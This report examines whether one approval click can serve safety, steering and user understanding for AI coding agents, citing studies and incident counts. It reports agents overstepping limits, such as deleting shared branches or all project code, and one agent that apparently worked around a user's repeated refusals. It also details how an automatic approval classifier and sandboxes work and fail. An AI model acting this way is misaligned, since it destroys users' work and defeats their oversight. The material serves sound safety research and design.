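# One approval click for safety, steering and understanding: does combining them weaken each?

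## What an approval click is asked to do

An AI agent is a system, usually built on a large language model, that carries out a task by taking actions itself, such as running commands, editing files and sending messages. Some of those actions are hard or impossible to undo, so agents often pause and ask the user to approve or refuse the next one. This request, called a permission prompt, has become a standard safeguard. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) found approval during a run in 15 of the 21 production agent systems they studied in April 2026. Developers and users expect the same click to provide safety, keep the work on the course the user wants, and leave the user knowing what the agent did. A decision point with all three jobs is a combined checkpoint, and it is an open question whether it does each job worse than a separate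 arrangement would.

Suppose a programmer tells a coding agent to clean up the old test data in a project. The agent looks through the folders, picks one called "test_data_old", and asks to run a command that deletes the folder and its contents. By clicking "approve", the programmer answers three questions at once. The first is whether the command is safe, since the folder might hold the only copy of a colleague's results. The second is whether the command does what the programmer wanted, since "clean up" could have meant archiving the files or removing only last year's. The third is whether the programmer understands what the command will do and why the agent picked that folder. If not, they won't know why tests that need the data fail the next day.

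Real incidents come close to this one. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering account of its coding agent, describes a user who asked the agent to clean up old branches, the parallel versions in which programmers keep unfinished code. The agent issued a command to delete branches on the shared server that matched a pattern, although the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) collects 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In one, the agent deleted files that the user had asked it to archive. In another, the user told the agent to delete only the files it had created, but it deleted all the project's code.

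### How a permission prompt arises

A language model produces only text, but that text can include a structured request to run a command or edit a document. A surrounding program, the harness, carries out the request. In the cycle Zhong and colleagues describe, the harness may first pause and ask the user to approve it. If the user approves, the harness carries out the request and returns the result to the model, which then issues its next request. A session can include hundreds of these rounds. In the example, the pause comes between the proposal and the deletion, so a refusal leaves the folder intact.

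A refusal does not end the task, though, and the agent commonly looks for another way to finish it. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115. One interviewee had refused several requests from Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Eventually the agent stopped asking and carried on working, and the interviewee thought it had found a way around the refusals. "No" to deleting the test folder could mean "leave this folder alone" or "delete nothing at all", and a refuse button doesn't let the user specify which.

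Products differ in what triggers a prompt. According to Wang and colleagues' survey, some ask before nearly every action. Others let the agent work freely inside a sandbox, a walled-off area of the machine, and ask only when it needs to go outside. A match with a list of dangerous commands, an estimate of risk, rules the user wrote, or the agent's low confidence can also trigger a prompt. A list of dangerous commands would probably catch the deletion in the example, but a sandbox that includes the project folder could let it run without a prompt.

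Approval prompts do not always go to the user. According to OpenAI's documentation, Codex sends them to the user by default but has a setting that passes eligible ones to a reviewer agent. In Claude Code, automatic review is now the default for new interactive sessions. According to Anthropic's documentation, these sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions, and users who want to see most requests have to switch to Manual mode. Michael and Roesner (2026) tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026 for *How Agents Ask for Permission* and found that they tended toward two extremes, either frequent prompts or automatic review with little transparency or user control.

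The available answers vary as well. The table below arranges the types that Wang and colleagues found, with the running example added.

| Response option | Where it appears | What it would mean for the test folder |
|---|---|---|
| Allow or deny | ChatGPT Actions, Manus | The folder goes or it stays |
| Allow or deny, with memory | Claude Code, Copilot CLI, Manus | The folder goes, and later deletions may run without a prompt |
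| Approve, edit or reject | LangChain | The user narrows the command to last year's files, then approves |
| Approve with comments | Devin, Microsoft Agent Framework | The user approves and adds an instruction to keep the colleague's results |
| Graded permission | Cursor, set by an administrator | Deletions may bring a warning, an extra confirmation or a block |

Memory is the most common of these options in production. OpenAI's Codex, for example, lets users approve an action once or approve that type of action for the whole session. A user who makes the second choice when asked about deleting one folder also permits deletions that the agent has not yet proposed. Editing and commenting let the user redirect the agent, which a yes or no barely does. None of the options requires the user to show that they have understood anything.

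What an approval prompt shows limits what anyone can understand from it. Wang and colleagues observe that the fullest displays, such as a written plan or a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after a change, come with the rarer kinds of approval, while the everyday prompt shows a single raw command. That command may not show what it will do. Zhong and colleagues give the example of a prompt to run a setup script, which looks routine but authorises whatever code the script contains if approved.

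### Plan approval and review of finished work

A permission prompt covers one action, just before it happens. Plan approval comes earlier and covers the whole course of the work. In Claude Code's plan mode, the agent reads files and writes a proposal, and normally edits nothing until the user accepts it. The user can send the plan back with changes or rewrite it in a text editor. For the test data, a plan might propose to find files that nobody has used for a year, list them, delete them and run the tests. A user who wanted an archive could say so before the agent tried to delete anything. People seem to treat plan approval as a different sort of question from a permission prompt, since *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of plans. But the same answer that accepts a plan also determines how closely the later actions are checked, because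 one option starts automatic review and another has the user approve each edit.

Review of finished work comes last, when the user reads the changed code, runs it, and keeps or discards the result. This works for edits the user can reverse, but it works for the deleted folder only if something has preserved the contents. Zhong and colleagues built a file system that does this by holding an agent's changes in a staging area until the user commits them. Without such a safeguard, reviewing the code may reveal nothing, because some effects of an agent's actions never appear in the code.

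Developers who carefully review an agent's code do not always review its actions as carefully. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. Of those who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the generated code, 61% also said they often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the other developers the figure was 67%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Both habits are self-reported, but they were reported by the same people, so the result is harder to explain as a difference between careful and careless respondents.

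### Three purposes that can come apart

Harm prevention means stopping actions that would cause serious or irreversible damage, whatever their source, including the agent's mistake, a hidden instruction in a web page or the user's own request. Steering means keeping or returning the agent to what the user wants done and how. Comprehension is the user's ability, as shown by a test, to say what the agent did, predict its effects and build on it. A test is needed because people can wrongly believe they are well informed. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 73% of respondents said they fully understood their agents, while almost half of the interviewees, who spoke at greater length, described only partial understanding or none.

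Each purpose can succeed while the other two fail. Suppose the user notices that the test folder is on a drive the whole team shares, gets alarmed and refuses. The refusal prevents harm, because the data survive. But steering fails, because the agent then compresses the files, which the user did not want either. Understanding fails too, because the user still does not know what the files contain.

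Suppose the user wants to delete only last year's files and sees that the command covers the entire folder. They refuse and type a correction, and the agent deletes exactly the files they had in mind. Steering has succeeded, but the user did not know that those files were the colleague's only copy.

A user can understand a command and still approve it when it is neither safe nor what they want. For example, a user with a deadline might read the command, check the folder, and know which files will be deleted, which tests will break and that no backup exists. They would rather archive the files, but they approve the command because arguing with the agent would take longer. The command then does the damage they expected, and the work goes in a direction they didn't want.

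Steering and harm prevention overlap when an agent overreaches, meaning it goes beyond what the user asked for or authorised. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent full permission and found that it sometimes created extra files and changed the project's introductory document. This was a steering failure that did no serious harm. Deleting a shared database without being asked would be a failure of both steering and harm prevention. Developers seem to encounter the milder kind more often. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% gave a misunderstood task or a wrong direction as a reason for stepping in, compared with 34% for a risky or destructive command.

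Automatic reviewers provide further evidence that danger and consent are separate judgements. When Anthropic examined the dangerous actions its reviewing model had let through, it found that in most cases the model had identified the danger but misjudged what the user had permitted. The model took a loosely related remark, such as a request to clean up some code, as consent to a destructive step that the remark did not cover. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) describes an automatic approver for coding agents that is instructed to assess the authorised goal and scope independently of the command's effects. It does not assess the user's understanding. Such a reviewer can approve a command whether or not the user understands it, so if it replaces the user's click, that understanding has to come from somewhere else.

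The click also leaves a record of who is responsible. The file system that Zhong and colleagues built logs requests for sensitive files with results such as "user-allowed" and "user-denied". A "user-allowed" entry looks the same whether the user studied the request or clicked from habit.

### Misses, false refusals and habituation

Two error rates describe how well a reviewer, human or automatic, sorts good actions from bad. The miss rate is the share of actions that should be stopped but that the reviewer approves. The false refusal rate is the share of acceptable actions that the reviewer refuses. If four of 100 delete requests should be stopped, a user who approves everything is right 96 times but has a miss rate of 100%. A user who refuses everything has a miss rate of zero but a false refusal rate of 100%. A high approval rate, such as the 97% that Anthropic reports for permission prompts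 in Claude Code, can reflect good review if few requests were bad, but it can also reflect no review at all.

Lowering either the false-refusal rate or the miss rate tends to raise the other. Anthropic's first version of auto mode began with a fast filter that wrongly blocked 8.5% of 10,000 ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of 52 dangerous ones. A slower second check of the actions it flagged cut false refusals to 0.4% but raised misses to 17%.

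What counts as an error depends on the purpose of the approval. Approving the deletion of backed-up files that the user wanted to keep is a miss, or wrongful approval, for steering but probably not for harm prevention. Comprehension has no miss rate, so researchers have to measure it by asking questions. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, measured misses, false refusals and comprehension on the same decisions. In one request shown to their 80 volunteers, an agent asked to send an auditor a file that it had filled, several steps earlier, with data the user had said not to share. With a conventional prompt, participants approved 55% of the forbidden requests, refused 8% of the legitimate ones and scored 57% on comprehension. With a display that restated the user's restriction and explained the combined consequence of the agent's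 steps, the figures were 24%, 14% and 82%. Most of the fall in misses came from giving people more information, regardless of how it was arranged. The rise in false refusals amounts to seven decisions out of 120, which is too few to be reliable evidence, but a study that counted only misses would not have detected it.

Habituation, a weakening response to a repeated stimulus, can make users less careful with approval prompts over time. A third of the people Salerno and colleagues surveyed about permission requests said they had become less careful with them. Anthropic found a similar decline in behaviour, with paid testers blocking about 17% of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness could cause the same decline, so the figures are consistent with habituation but don't prove it. Either way, a user's miss rate on the test folder depends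 partly on how many harmless prompts came before it.

### What "weaken" is measured against

Testing whether combining purposes weakens them requires a standard of comparison, and there are two candidates. The first holds human attention constant. A programmer with thirty seconds for the clean-up could spend them all on the single prompt, or spend ten on the agent's plan, ten on whether the deletion is dangerous and ten on a short account of the result. If the divided arrangement does better on the same cases, then combining the purposes weakens them.

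The other candidate compares the click with a mechanism dedicated to one purpose, which may be automatic, such as a model that blocks destructive commands or a file system that can restore the folder. Most existing studies make only this second comparison. In Anthropic's experiment, 1,053 testers caught 13.6% of the planted commands and auto mode caught 89%. That is strong evidence for trusting auto mode over the testers with dangerous commands, but it does not explain why the testers missed so many. They may have been focused on the coding task, grown used to the prompts, or been unable to recognise a dangerous command. In the last case, a prompt devoted to danger alone would have helped them little.

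A dedicated mechanism does not always perform better, either. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated day of agent actions. Some approved each action, some had a model review them, and some wrote standing rules in advance. Action-by-action approval blocked the most overreach. The rules blocked 20 percentage points less than that, and 14.5 points less than the model. Yan compares the designs as wholes, and they differ in several ways at once, so this result, like Anthropic's, cannot isolate the effect of combining purposes.

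OpenAI gives a reason to expect that separation helps. The agent doing the work is under pressure to finish, which pushes it to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, while a separate reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. This argument is about models, and the first comparison addresses whether the same pressure acts on a programmer who wants the clean-up finished.

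## Stopping harmful actions

For a permission prompt to stop a harmful action, the user has to notice that the prompt deserves attention, work out what the command says, foresee what it will do on this machine, and then refuse. For the test folder, the first two steps take a few seconds. The third requires knowing that the folder holds a colleague's only copy, which the screen doesn't show. A user who fails at any step approves the deletion, so people can miss most harmful actions without being especially careless. Someone who managed each step 60% of the time would catch only about 13% of them (0.6⁴ ≈ 0.13).

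### Where review breaks down

Zhong and colleagues looked for the causes of file damage in their 290 public reports, which cover 13 agent products and run from February 2024 to March 2026. In 158 of the reports an agent had done confirmed harm, and the rest describe an attack that someone demonstrated or a weakness that someone spotted. The researchers assigned causes to the model, the harness and the user's review, and one report could have several. The user's review contributed to 105. In 80 of these the user had approved actions automatically, in some cases by switching prompts off altogether, so there was nothing to notice. In 31 the prompt showed a command without its effects. (A few reports fall into both groups.)

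These counts can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because a user who refuses a bad command has nothing to report. But they suggest that when review fails, it most often fails before anyone reads a prompt. Of the reports that made clear whether the user could get the files back, 40% described losses that nobody could fully repair.

Users who read every prompt may still struggle to understand what they are approving. When a user asked Codex to replace one word in a file, Codex requested approval for a script that also checked that the file existed and searched it afterwards. In a set of simple file tasks, its longest command was 330 characters long.

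A command's effects can be even harder to foresee. Zhong and colleagues built 11 small projects in which a routine command, such as one that checks code style or builds a package, also deleted or overwrote files. The code responsible was a readable script in some projects and a compiled program without source code in others. Claude Code ran the destructive command in 10 of the 11 projects. Codex tried each command in its sandbox, hit a restriction, and asked the user for permission to run it outside. The researchers did not count this as a success, because the request named the command but not its hidden effects, so a user would have had little reason to refuse.

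People also approve actions that they can see go too far. Yan's participants read plain-language descriptions that included the data, the recipient or the amount of money. Seven of the 18 actions went beyond the task. Participants who decided on every action blocked 59.6% of the actions that went beyond the task. In another group, a model selected all seven for a human decision, and people still approved 46% of them. Among those who decided on every action, 88% approved an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% approved a public post announcing that the user was travelling. Some of these approvals were probably sensible, since a call to the airport harms nobody.

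### The experiment with 1,053 testers

Anthropic's August 2026 experiment measured all four steps at once. The company hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment instead of on their own projects, and they knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. The dangerous command did not run even if the tester approved it.

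Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. Auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89%. It blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers refused just six that it had allowed, so both caught 137 commands and both missed 110. Adding the testers' refusals to auto mode's would have raised the total only from 937 to 943. Testers refused 15% of the commands that auto mode blocked but only 5% of the 116 that it missed, where their refusals would have been most useful. Anthropic does not report how often the testers or auto mode stopped harmless commands in these sessions, so the two can't be compared on that measure.

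Auto mode stopped dangerous commands at a steady rate through a session, while the share of testers who stopped them fell from about 17% to about 5%. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the decline compares different people, and those who reached 50 prompts may have been quicker to click from the start. Early in the session, before repetition could have had much effect, about 83% of testers approved the command. Tiredness and habituation during the session therefore don't explain the low starting rate, though testers may have brought the habit of approving from other software.

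Usage records also suggest that people pay little attention to prompts. Approval rates for permission prompts have stayed high, at 93% in Anthropic's March 2026 account of auto mode and 97% more recently. Many users have also arranged to see fewer prompts. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without asking. The company counts 5% who allowed any shell command and another 43% whose rules were broad enough to have much the same effect. It also found that 62% of users had at some point bypassed permissions or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions started with permission prompts bypassed.

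To find out how often harm followed, Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, using only accounts that had agreed to share their data. A model graded each session from 0 to 10 on how severe any harm was and on how explicitly the user had asked for the action. A severity of 7 meant damage such as deleting rows from a live database. Harm of 7 or more that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode.

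Unlike the experiment, these sessions involved real projects. However, users chose the mode themselves, because auto mode was still optional. Anthropic recommends that people review the agent's actions themselves when making high-stakes changes to live systems. If users followed that advice, the riskiest work ended up in the manual group, and some of the difference between 6.3% and 2.4% comes from the type of work rather than from who reviewed it.

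### Why the testers missed it

Anthropic sells the automatic check and also designed the study that favours it. Simon Willison, a software developer who writes about AI tools, responded to the results the next day. He accepted that auto mode is better than constantly asking people to approve actions, but pointed to the 11% of dangerous commands it still allowed. He also asked for more independent confirmation, above all on prompt injection, where an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads. Anthropic had commissioned an outside firm to run 72 prompt injection scenarios ten times each, and none succeeded against its models in auto mode. But only 0.09% succeeded against its latest models with no check, so the test provides little evidence of what the check itself contributes.

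The setting also matters, because the testers had no files of their own or colleagues at risk, which could have made them careless. Developers working on their own projects know more about what a command might destroy, but they also have deadlines and were not being evaluated. It is hard to say which group would be more careful. The approval rate was also high in ordinary use, so the test environment alone is unlikely to have produced the result.

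The more serious gap for this report's question is that no group of testers used a prompt meant only for safety. The experiment is good evidence that the ordinary prompt fails to stop harm, but not that combining safety with steering and understanding causes the failure.

A rival explanation, unrelated to multiple purposes, is that people miss things that rarely occur. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts that Wolfe and colleagues first measured this in 2005 by having people search displays for a target. When the share of displays containing a target was cut from 50% to 1%, the share of targets they missed rose from 7% to 30%. Researchers have since found the same effect in searches for driving hazards, weapons in baggage and tumours in mammograms.

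Experts who have only one thing to look for also miss it more often when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of a hospital's breast screening service over nine months. They added them slowly enough that only about 1% of the cases the radiologists read showed cancer. The 14 radiologists who took part missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the images showed cancer, and missed 12%. The frequency of cancer was not the only difference, because the radiologists knew that the laboratory session was a study. Still, they missed more cancers during normal screening, when they presumably had more reason to be careful because they thought all the patients were real.

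Psychologists distinguish two ways in which a searcher can get worse. Sensitivity, written d′, is how well the person tells targets from everything else. The criterion, written c, is how much evidence the person wants before reporting a target. Both come from the hit rate H, which is one minus the miss rate, and the false alarm rate F, which for a permission prompt is the false refusal rate:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

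c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve. The radiologists' false alarm rate was 27% when cancer was common and 20% when it was rare. Using their rates in the formulas, the criterion rises from about −0.28 to 0.16, meaning they became more reluctant to report cancer, and their sensitivity falls from about 1.8 to 1.4.

Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. They found that when targets were rare, people's criterion shifted strongly towards answering "absent" (a standardised difference of 1.80), with no reliable change in sensitivity. Small studies tended to report the biggest shifts, a sign of publication bias, so the true effect may be smaller. If approval prompts work the same way, many of the testers could have recognised the dangerous command but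 had stopped expecting one.

The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every trial whether they had been right. Users of coding agents get a rough version of this feedback, because when they approve a command and nothing goes wrong, approving seems to have been correct. But they rarely find out as quickly when they have approved a harmful command, and nobody has tested whether this kind of feedback has the same effect.

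Rarity probably explains part of the testers' 86% miss rate, but it would explain all of it only if its effect were extreme. The testers saw one dangerous command in a session that could include more than 50 prompts, and searchers in the laboratory miss about 30% of targets at similar frequencies. Miss rates can be higher when targets are much rarer. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes players of a baggage-screening game who spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. The players also knew what they were looking for, whereas nobody had told the testers to look for anything. Yan's participants blocked far more and met overreach in more than a third of their actions, but they differed from the testers in so many other ways that the comparison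 is weak evidence about rarity.

The two explanations may not be fully separate. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, had 60 people search for a letter T among Ls and asked them after a quarter of the trials whether they had been thinking about something else. In most of the analyses, wandering attention accounted for most of the rare-target effect. A programmer whose mind wanders from the safety question will often be thinking about the code, which is what steering and comprehension require. In that case, the rarity of harmful actions would let attention drift from safety, and the other purposes would occupy it. This is speculation, but it means evidence for the rare-target effect is not automatically evidence against the idea that combining purposes does harm.

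### Sandboxes, rules and undo

Several mechanisms prevent harm without relying on the user to notice it. A sandbox limits which files and network addresses the agent's commands can reach. Of six major coding agents that Zhong and colleagues compared, two had a sandbox on by default, three offered one as an option and one had none. Setting the sandbox's limits is difficult. A tight sandbox blocks test suites and builds that need files outside it, yet still leaves every file inside it exposed. When a command fails inside the sandbox, many agents offer to run it again outside, so the user again has to decide whether to approve it.

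Fixed rules allow, block or hold for approval any command that matches a pattern, and some agents come with more than a hundred of them. A rule applies as consistently to the five-hundredth command as to the first. But it matches a command's text, not its effect, and filters of this kind contributed to 52 of the 290 reports. Rules can also be too rigid for the task. One user of Cursor, a code editor with a built-in agent, turned off its deletion protection so that the agent could delete duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

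Undo removes the need to foresee an action's effect. In the file system that Zhong and colleagues built, the agent receives a list of changed files after each command and can return to an earlier state. When they repeated their 11 destructive tasks with this file system, Claude Code spotted and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the damage looked like part of the job, as when a deployment script copied the source code and then deleted the original. Those changes stayed in the staging area, where the user could still reject them.

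Undoing an agent's actions cannot retrieve a password that has already reached a stranger. The file system therefore still requires the user's permission before an agent reads sensitive files, but the prompt shows the file rather than the command. On 112 routine tasks, it interrupted the user an average of 0.4 times per task, compared with 0.9 for Claude Code alone. Willison, too, prefers to limit what agents can reach, so that a bad instruction can do little damage.

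### The two-stage classifier

In Anthropic's March 2026 design of auto mode, low-risk actions such as reading files run without review. The rest go to a classifier, a model that allows or blocks each one. Its instructions include more than twenty default rules against actions such as irreversible deletion, sending internal data outside, weakening security settings and interfering with other people's work. The classifier's first stage gives a one-word verdict and leans towards blocking. A second stage runs only if the first blocks the action, and it reasons through the same material before making the final decision.

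The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's actions. Anthropic removed the agent's explanations so that the agent could not persuade the classifier to make a bad decision. It also removed the results of earlier actions, because those could contain an attacker's instructions. A person answering a permission prompt can still be swayed by a plausible explanation. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer route. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the system stops the agent and asks the user.

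The full check's false refusal rate of 0.4% is more reliable than its miss rate of 17%, which is based on about nine misses in 52 cases and could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The check missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside. Anthropic wrote that switching to auto mode is arguably a step backwards for someone who already reviews every action carefully. The later experiment suggests that few people review that carefully, but it measured average testers, so it doesn't show how well an engineer who spends two minutes on each command on a live database would do.

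### Harm depends on what the user allowed

The classifier needs to know what the user asked for, because an identical command to delete a folder can be harmful in one session and the purpose of the task in another. Its usual mistake is to recognise a danger but misjudge what the user permitted. Anthropic tried to avoid this by removing the user's messages from the classifier's input, so that it judged the action alone. This version missed the fewest dangerous actions of any Anthropic tested, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

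Some harms can be recognized without such context. Anthropic later added a category of actions that the classifier should never approve, including sending a company's secrets outside the company. A user who still wants to do this has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. Such a rule works only for actions that hardly anyone has a good reason to request.

For everything else, the check can only be as accurate as its information about what the user permitted. In *Measuring the Permission Gate*, Ji, Li and colleagues (2026) tested auto mode on requests that left unclear which targets were permitted or how much risk was acceptable. Among the actions that reached the classifier, it missed 70% of those that exceeded what the user had permitted and blocked 32% of those that did not. They attribute the difference between the 70% miss rate and Anthropic's 17% to the very different kind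 of task.

In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the same set of tasks to find out what the checkers lacked. They ran Claude Code, Codex and Qwen Code, a coding agent from the Chinese company Alibaba, and recorded 143 actions that affected something outside the permitted targets. In one task, the user asked the agent to delete old experiment files, and it proposed deleting another person's. The three automatic checkers approved between 54% and 93% of such actions. Stronger models did not reliably help. More information about the affected files and jobs did not reliably help either, because 132 of the 143 actions broke a rule that appeared nowhere in the request or in anything the agent had read. Information that a file belongs to someone else doesn't help a checker unless it is also told that the user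 meant only their own files.

The researchers then added a sentence to each request stating whose files, in which environment and for which component, the agent could change. They submitted the same actions to the same checkers again:

| Checker | Misses, original request | Misses, limits stated | False refusals, original request | False refusals, limits stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 67% | 8% | 42% | 2% |
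| Codex | 92% | 20–26% | 10% | 3% |
| Qwen Code | 80% | 20% | 29% | 2% |

The added sentence reduced both kinds of error, so in signal detection terms it improved sensitivity instead of moving the criterion. Information about the targets then became useful too. In a separate comparison across ten model settings, stating the limits cut misses from 58% to 9%, and adding the results of the agent's earlier commands cut them to 2%. When the agents repeated the whole tasks with the limits stated, they proposed no out-of-bounds actions in 384 runs.

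These conditions are favourable because Yang and colleagues took their added sentences from the benchmark's answer key, so each was complete and correct. A real user would have to think of the limits and write them down, and may be reluctant to do so. When Yan asked participants to set standing rules for an agent, they chose "ask me" in 114 of 140 cases. The benchmark's requests are also deliberately vague, and many of the actions that Yang and colleagues count as misses would do little damage.

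One of their results suggests that an automatic reviewer can also conflate authorisation with risk. Codex's checker rates how well the user authorised each action and how risky it is. When the limits were stated, it rated 76 of the 84 out-of-bounds actions as poorly authorised. It blocked all 46 of these that it considered high-risk, but approved 16 of the 30 that it considered medium-risk. In 15 of those 16 cases, its stated reasons included that the action was reversible or small in scale. These approvals are defensible as harm prevention, but they fail a user who had told the agent to leave those files alone.

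## Keeping the agent on course

A user who tells an agent to leave certain files alone expects it to obey even if touching them would do no damage. Steering also covers choices that have little to do with safety, such as which method to use, how much to change and when to stop. Permission prompts are a poor tool for steering because they show the work one action at a time, and a series of acceptable actions can add up to the wrong approach.

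Suppose the agent cleaning up the test data decides that "old" means untouched for a year. It asks to list the files by date, then to move the oldest to an archive folder, edit the tests that used them, and run the tests. Each step is reversible and looks like part of a clean-up. But the oldest files are the reference results that the team compares every new version against. The user would never have chosen age as the rule, and no prompt shows it. If the user becomes suspicious at the third request, the agent has already moved the files.

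Developers describe similar problems. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 experienced developers, 12 of them at one large technology company. One said that an agent would make an important technical decision in one part of a project and, hours later, a different one elsewhere. Either choice might have worked alone, but the mixture was a "hodgepodge". One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees gave an agent access to a whole workspace, asked it to change one project, and found that it had also changed others, which its permissions allowed.

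A prompt can still help with steering when a request looks out of place. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 67% of respondents said they were less likely to approve a request that didn't fit the task, and 64% said they checked unexpected requests more carefully. A request to edit the payroll system during the test-data clean-up would probably get their attention, but a request to list files by date would not.

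### Rejected plans and rejected prompts

Claude Code users reject 39% of plans but only 3% of permission prompts, according to Anthropic. This shows that users are willing to say no to an agent, and often do when asked about its approach. The percentages don't establish that users think harder about plans than about prompts, though they may, because plans may need changing far more often than commands need stopping.

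If users catch 80% of the plans and 80% of the commands they would want to reject, then a 39% rejection rate implies that about 49% of plans were faulty, and a 3% rate implies that about 4% of commands were. Both figures are plausible, because a plan contains many choices and the agent writes it when it knows least about what the user wants, while most commands are probably safe and routine. The whole difference in rejection rates could therefore arise even if users review plans and commands with equal care. Anthropic's experiment with planted commands can't show whether they do, because it included no faulty plans.

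The percentages also measure different things. Anthropic does not define what counts as rejecting a plan, so the 39% may include plans that users liked but sent back to add a detail. Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, since the agent hasn't started the task. And a task usually has one plan but many prompts. In a session with one plan and 50 prompts, these rates would produce an average of 0.39 rejected plans and 1.5 refused prompts, so users could still be refusing prompts more often than they reject plans.

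### What a refusal doesn't tell the agent

A user might refuse to let the agent delete the test folder for any of several reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| What the user means | What the agent should do next |
|---|---|
| "That's dangerous" | Leave the folder alone, and don't delete its contents with another command |
| "That's the wrong approach" | Archive the files instead |
| "Not now" | Do the other work first and ask again later |
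| "I don't understand" | Explain what the folder contains and why it should go, then ask again |

A refuse button sends the same answer in all four cases. The agent might respond by looking for another way to clear the folder. That is sensible after "not now" only if the agent waits first, and it could be disastrous if the user meant "that's dangerous". Some users also refuse because they would rather do the job themselves. One of Salerno and colleagues' interviewees asks the agent why it wants to delete something and, if the reason is good, prefers to delete it by hand.

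The interviewee whose Codex agent stopped asking after several refusals ran into this ambiguity and could not tell whether the agent's new approach still respected the boundary they had tried to set. Salerno and colleagues note that carrying on after a refusal doesn't necessarily mean evading it. If the user won't let an agent read a password file, for example, the agent may be able to finish the task without a password, which could be what the user hoped for. "Don't read that file" is a narrower instruction than "don't do anything that needs my password", and the researchers recommend that tools let users specify which they mean. The account comes from one person, so it shows that the problem can occur but not how common it is.

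Letting users edit or comment on a request solves part of the problem. If the user narrows the delete command to last year's files, the edit defines exactly what the agent may run this time, but not what it should do with the next folder. A comment can express any of the meanings in the table and can apply to the whole task, as in "archive everything and delete nothing".

The user still has to find the right words, however, and the agent has to follow them. One developer in Dhanorkar and colleagues' study thought everyone struggles to explain a task coherently in the 15 seconds or so it takes to write a prompt. Another found that correcting an agent partway through did not get it back on track, so they stopped it, rewrote the instructions and started again. An agent can also misread a comment or lose track of it later.

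### When to check

Single actions are too small to reveal a bad approach, but waiting until the end lets the agent build on its mistakes. Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Users Check?*, treat choosing the best moment in between as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people supervise agents on tasks such as booking travel and filling a shopping cart. When something went wrong, most people *confirmed* whether the result matched what they wanted, *diagnosed* the problem by going through the agent's steps from the beginning, *corrected* the agent, and waited while it *redid* the work from the first mistake onwards.

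The model turns this pattern into an expected time. Suppose the user has verified everything up to step i and will next check after step j. The expected time needed to get the rest of the task right is:

T(i, j) = C + P · V(j) + Σ Qₘ · [Dₘ + Fₘ + Rₘ + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the check takes, and P is the chance that every step from i + 1 to j is right. V(j) is the expected time remaining after step j if the later checks come at the best points. The sum covers each step m from i + 1 to j, and Qₘ is the chance that the first mistake is at step m. In that case the user spends Dₘ inspecting the steps up to m and Fₘ explaining the correction. The agent then spends Rₘ redoing steps m to j, and the user has verified the work only as far as step m − 1. The formula leaves out the first run through the steps, which takes the same time under any schedule. A program finds the best schedule by starting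 at the last step and working backwards.

If a task has 20 one-minute steps, each with a 3% chance of going wrong, the chance that all 20 are right is 0.97²⁰, or 54%. A user who checks only at the end will therefore find a mistake in nearly half of runs. If the user checks every five steps, the chance that a given five are all right is 0.97⁵, or 86%. Mistakes are just as likely over the whole run, but each one spoils less work. A mistake at step 3 spoils 18 minutes of work if the user checks only at the end, and three minutes if they check after step 5.

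With equal steps, the formula gives an average of (0.03 ÷ 0.97) × n(n + 1)/2 minutes spent redoing work for a stretch of n steps between checks. That comes to 6.5 minutes for one stretch of 20 steps and a total of 1.9 minutes for four stretches of five. The three extra checks cut redoing by about 4.6 minutes, so they save time overall if each takes less than about 90 seconds. Frequent checks are harder to justify on time alone when the agent makes fewer errors. At an error rate of 0.5% instead of 3%, the three extra checks would save only about 45 seconds in total, so each would have to take less than 15 seconds, which is hardly enough to read five steps properly.

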